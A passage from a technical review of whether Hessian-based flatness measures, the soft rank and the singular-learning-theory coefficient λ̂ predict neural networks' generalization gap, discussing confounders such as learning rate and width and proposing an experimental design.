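| Squared weight norm | 0.18 | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| Trace × squared weight norm | 0.24 | 0.33 | −0.41 |
| Trace, with weight norm also controlled | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.49 |

On the two molecular tasks, the trace and top eigenvalue carry almost no information about the gap. Multiplying the trace by the squared weight norm, which approximates relative flatness, gives a modest positive correlation, but the norm alone correlates nearly as strongly.

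The strong negative values come from an unusual test on Hydrophobic Core, in which the networks train on the less functional half of the protein variants and are tested on the more functional half. Every test value therefore lies outside the training range, so the gap measures extrapolation as well as ordinary overfitting. The networks that did best on the test data had higher learning rates, greater width and less regularization than those that did best on held-out data from the training range. The result shows that greater curvature can accompany better performance under such a shift, but it is weak evidence about classifiers tested on images like those they were trained on.

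Among networks with two hidden layers of width 256, the correlation between the top eigenvalue and the gap on this task was −0.78. Width and depth can't explain the correlation because they were fixed, but Nagarsekar and colleagues mention no control for learning rate in this figure.

They show that learning rate also confounds the relationship between a different pair of measures. Their proxy for curvature, based on the size of the hidden units' activations, correlated at −0.55 with the top eigenvalue on Hydrophobic Core. Controlling for learning rate, width and depth shrank this to −0.14, mainly because higher learning rates raised the proxy and lowered the top eigenvalue. The same controls strengthened the correlation between the top eigenvalue and the gap from −0.19 to −0.48, which shows that training settings can also hide a relationship.

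Someone who chooses a network by its predicted gap between training and test loss may choose the wrong one, even if the prediction is accurate, because test loss is training loss plus the gap. A network that has learned little can have a small gap and a large test loss. This was mostly not a problem in Lau and colleagues' ResNet sweeps, because most training losses were near zero.

Nagarsekar and colleagues found an extreme case in a protein task called Amylase. In all 20 repetitions, the network with the lowest top eigenvalue gave the same output for every protein. Most of its hidden units had switched off, which left the output bias as the main source of curvature. If every unit in the last hidden layer is off, only the output bias affects the loss nearby, so λ is ½, the lowest value possible for such a network under squared error. Selecting by the exact λ would therefore also favour a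 network with constant output.

### Soft rank as a predictor

Shoham and colleagues' argument for the soft rank as a predictor of the gap starts from a classical formula, the Takeuchi information criterion. For a model fitted to n examples, the expected gap is approximately

trace(CH⁻¹)/n,

where C is the covariance of the gradients from single examples. If C equals the Hessian H, the trace simply counts the parameters. Adding a weight penalty of ½c‖w‖² replaces H⁻¹ by (H + cI)⁻¹, and the trace becomes the sum of h/(h + c), the soft rank. The predicted gap is then the soft rank divided by n.

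In a quadratic basin, a fully converged λ̂ is half the soft rank at the cutoff γ/(nβ). If that cutoff equals c, the predicted gap is 2λ̂/n. Evidence that the soft rank predicts the gap is therefore indirect evidence that λ̂ does too, but only when the cutoffs match and the quadratic approximation holds.

The derivation assumes a large number of examples and small weight decay. It also assumes that the network's errors and its confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. Finally, the network must be calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives a probability of 90% are right 90% of the time.

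If a network is not calibrated, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by an estimated ratio of its squared error to its uncertainty. For example, suppose a two-class network always gives one class a probability of 0.9. If it is right 90% of the time, its average squared error and uncertainty are both 0.18, so the factor is 1. At 80% accuracy, the factor is about 1.9, which nearly doubles the predicted gap at the same soft rank. On training data that the network classifies perfectly, the factor is 0.11, so this part of the gap can't be estimated from an overfitted network's training data.

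They tested the soft rank on small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They shrank the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels to keep the matrices manageable. The pool covered three architectures, three training-set sizes, three learning rates, three batch sizes and seven strengths of weight decay, and each network trained for 200,000 steps. They computed all measures on the training data, using the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian.

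| Measure | Kendall's τ with the generalization gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Log-determinant with the same cutoff | 0.82 |
| Soft rank, K-FAC approximation | 0.78 |
| Soft rank, diagonal entries only | 0.68 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Top eigenvalue | 0.08 |

Assuming no ties, a τ of 0.84 means the soft rank ordered about 92% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the trace and 54% for the top eigenvalue. The log-determinant, a sum of logarithms of 1 + h/c, did almost as well as the soft rank. Even the crude diagonal version of the soft rank did far better than the trace.

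However, the comparison favours the soft rank and log-determinant because they use the weight-decay coefficient, which varied by seven orders of magnitude across the pool, while the trace and top eigenvalue do not. Stronger weight decay raises the cutoff, which lowers the soft rank even when the Hessian stays the same, and it usually reduces overfitting too. If weight decay alone determined the order of the gaps, a measure based only on weight decay could reach a τ of 0.86 in a full grid of these settings. The dataset, its size and the architecture also matter, so 0.86 is only an upper limit on what weight decay could explain.

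Computing τ separately at each weight-decay strength would show how much the spectrum adds beyond weight decay. A soft rank with one cutoff for all networks would be even closer to λ̂, because the ResNet sweeps used the same γ and nβ for every network being compared.

The correlations also weakened as networks overfitted more, especially for the soft rank. This could matter for the ResNet18 networks with near-zero training loss, so a high τ over Shoham and colleagues' whole pool doesn't guarantee a similar τ among those networks.

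### Why λ/n does not guarantee a correlation

Singular learning theory contains a formula that links λ directly to test loss, but the formula applies to Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian predictor doesn't choose one setting of the parameters. It averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by their posterior probability. Its expected loss on a new example is the amount by which the expected free energy grows when the dataset goes from n to n + 1 examples. With a free energy of nL + λ log n, where L is the lowest achievable population loss, that growth is

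L + λ log((n + 1)/n) ≈ L + λ/n.

A network trained by SGD predicts from a single setting of the parameters, so its test loss can behave differently from a Bayesian predictor's. Suppose a model predicts y as ax, where the true a is 0 and y contains noise of variance 1. We can write a as w, w³ or w⁵ and give w a uniform prior. Then λ at the true solution is 1/2, 1/6 or 1/10, and the Bayesian predictor's expected excess loss falls in the same proportion. But minimizing the training loss gives the same a, and therefore the same predictions, in all three cases, so the trained model's expected excess loss is 1/(2n) whatever λ is.

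Even for Bayesian prediction, λ/n is the excess of test loss over the lowest achievable loss, not the gap between test and training loss. In Watanabe's theory, that gap depends on a second constant, the singular fluctuation, which can differ from λ.

Trained networks may also sit in basins with different population losses L. Lau and colleagues estimated λ̂ at around 1,000 for fully connected MNIST classifiers. Dividing by 60,000 training examples gives a λ/n of about 0.017, so a 10% difference in λ̂ would change the loss by only 0.0017. A slightly larger difference in L in the opposite direction would reverse the order that λ̂ predicts. The theory therefore makes a correlation between λ̂ and test error plausible, but experiments are needed to establish it.

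### What a test of λ̂ over a model pool would need

Lau and colleagues estimated λ̂ in their ResNet experiments, and the pool studies by Shoham, Nagarsekar, Tuci and their colleagues computed Hessian-based measures, but none of them reports both. A direct test would compute both for the same networks and correlate each with the generalization gap while holding learning rate and width fixed.

Controlling for width is especially important. Cullen and colleagues found that λ̂ grew in proportion to width in modular addition, and wider image classifiers often generalize better. Pooling networks of different widths could therefore produce a negative correlation between λ̂ and the gap, even if a lower λ̂ goes with a smaller gap at every width.

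Each group of networks would share a learning rate and width but differ in random seed, batch size or weight decay. Results from small groups are very uncertain, and τ has a standard deviation of 0.41 for five networks and two unrelated measures. Averaging over 20 independent groups reduces this to 0.09, so training five networks at each combination of five learning rates and four widths would be enough to detect a moderate correlation. This design would not reliably detect a weak correlation or separate two measures that perform almost equally well.

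The networks should reach similar training losses, and researchers should report test loss as well as the gap between training and test loss, so that collapsed or undertrained networks are not mistaken for good ones. The comparison would also need baselines: the weight norm, whichever training setting varies within the group, and half the soft rank at the sampler's effective cutoff.

The compute needed for an estimate depends mainly on the length of the chains. One ResNet18 estimate used 3,000 batches of 2,048 images, or about 123 passes through the training data, while training a network in the learning-rate sweep took 307. One such estimate per finished network would add about 40% to the training compute. Lowering the effective cutoff tenfold at the same step size would require chains about ten times longer, so each estimate would take four times as much compute as training the network.
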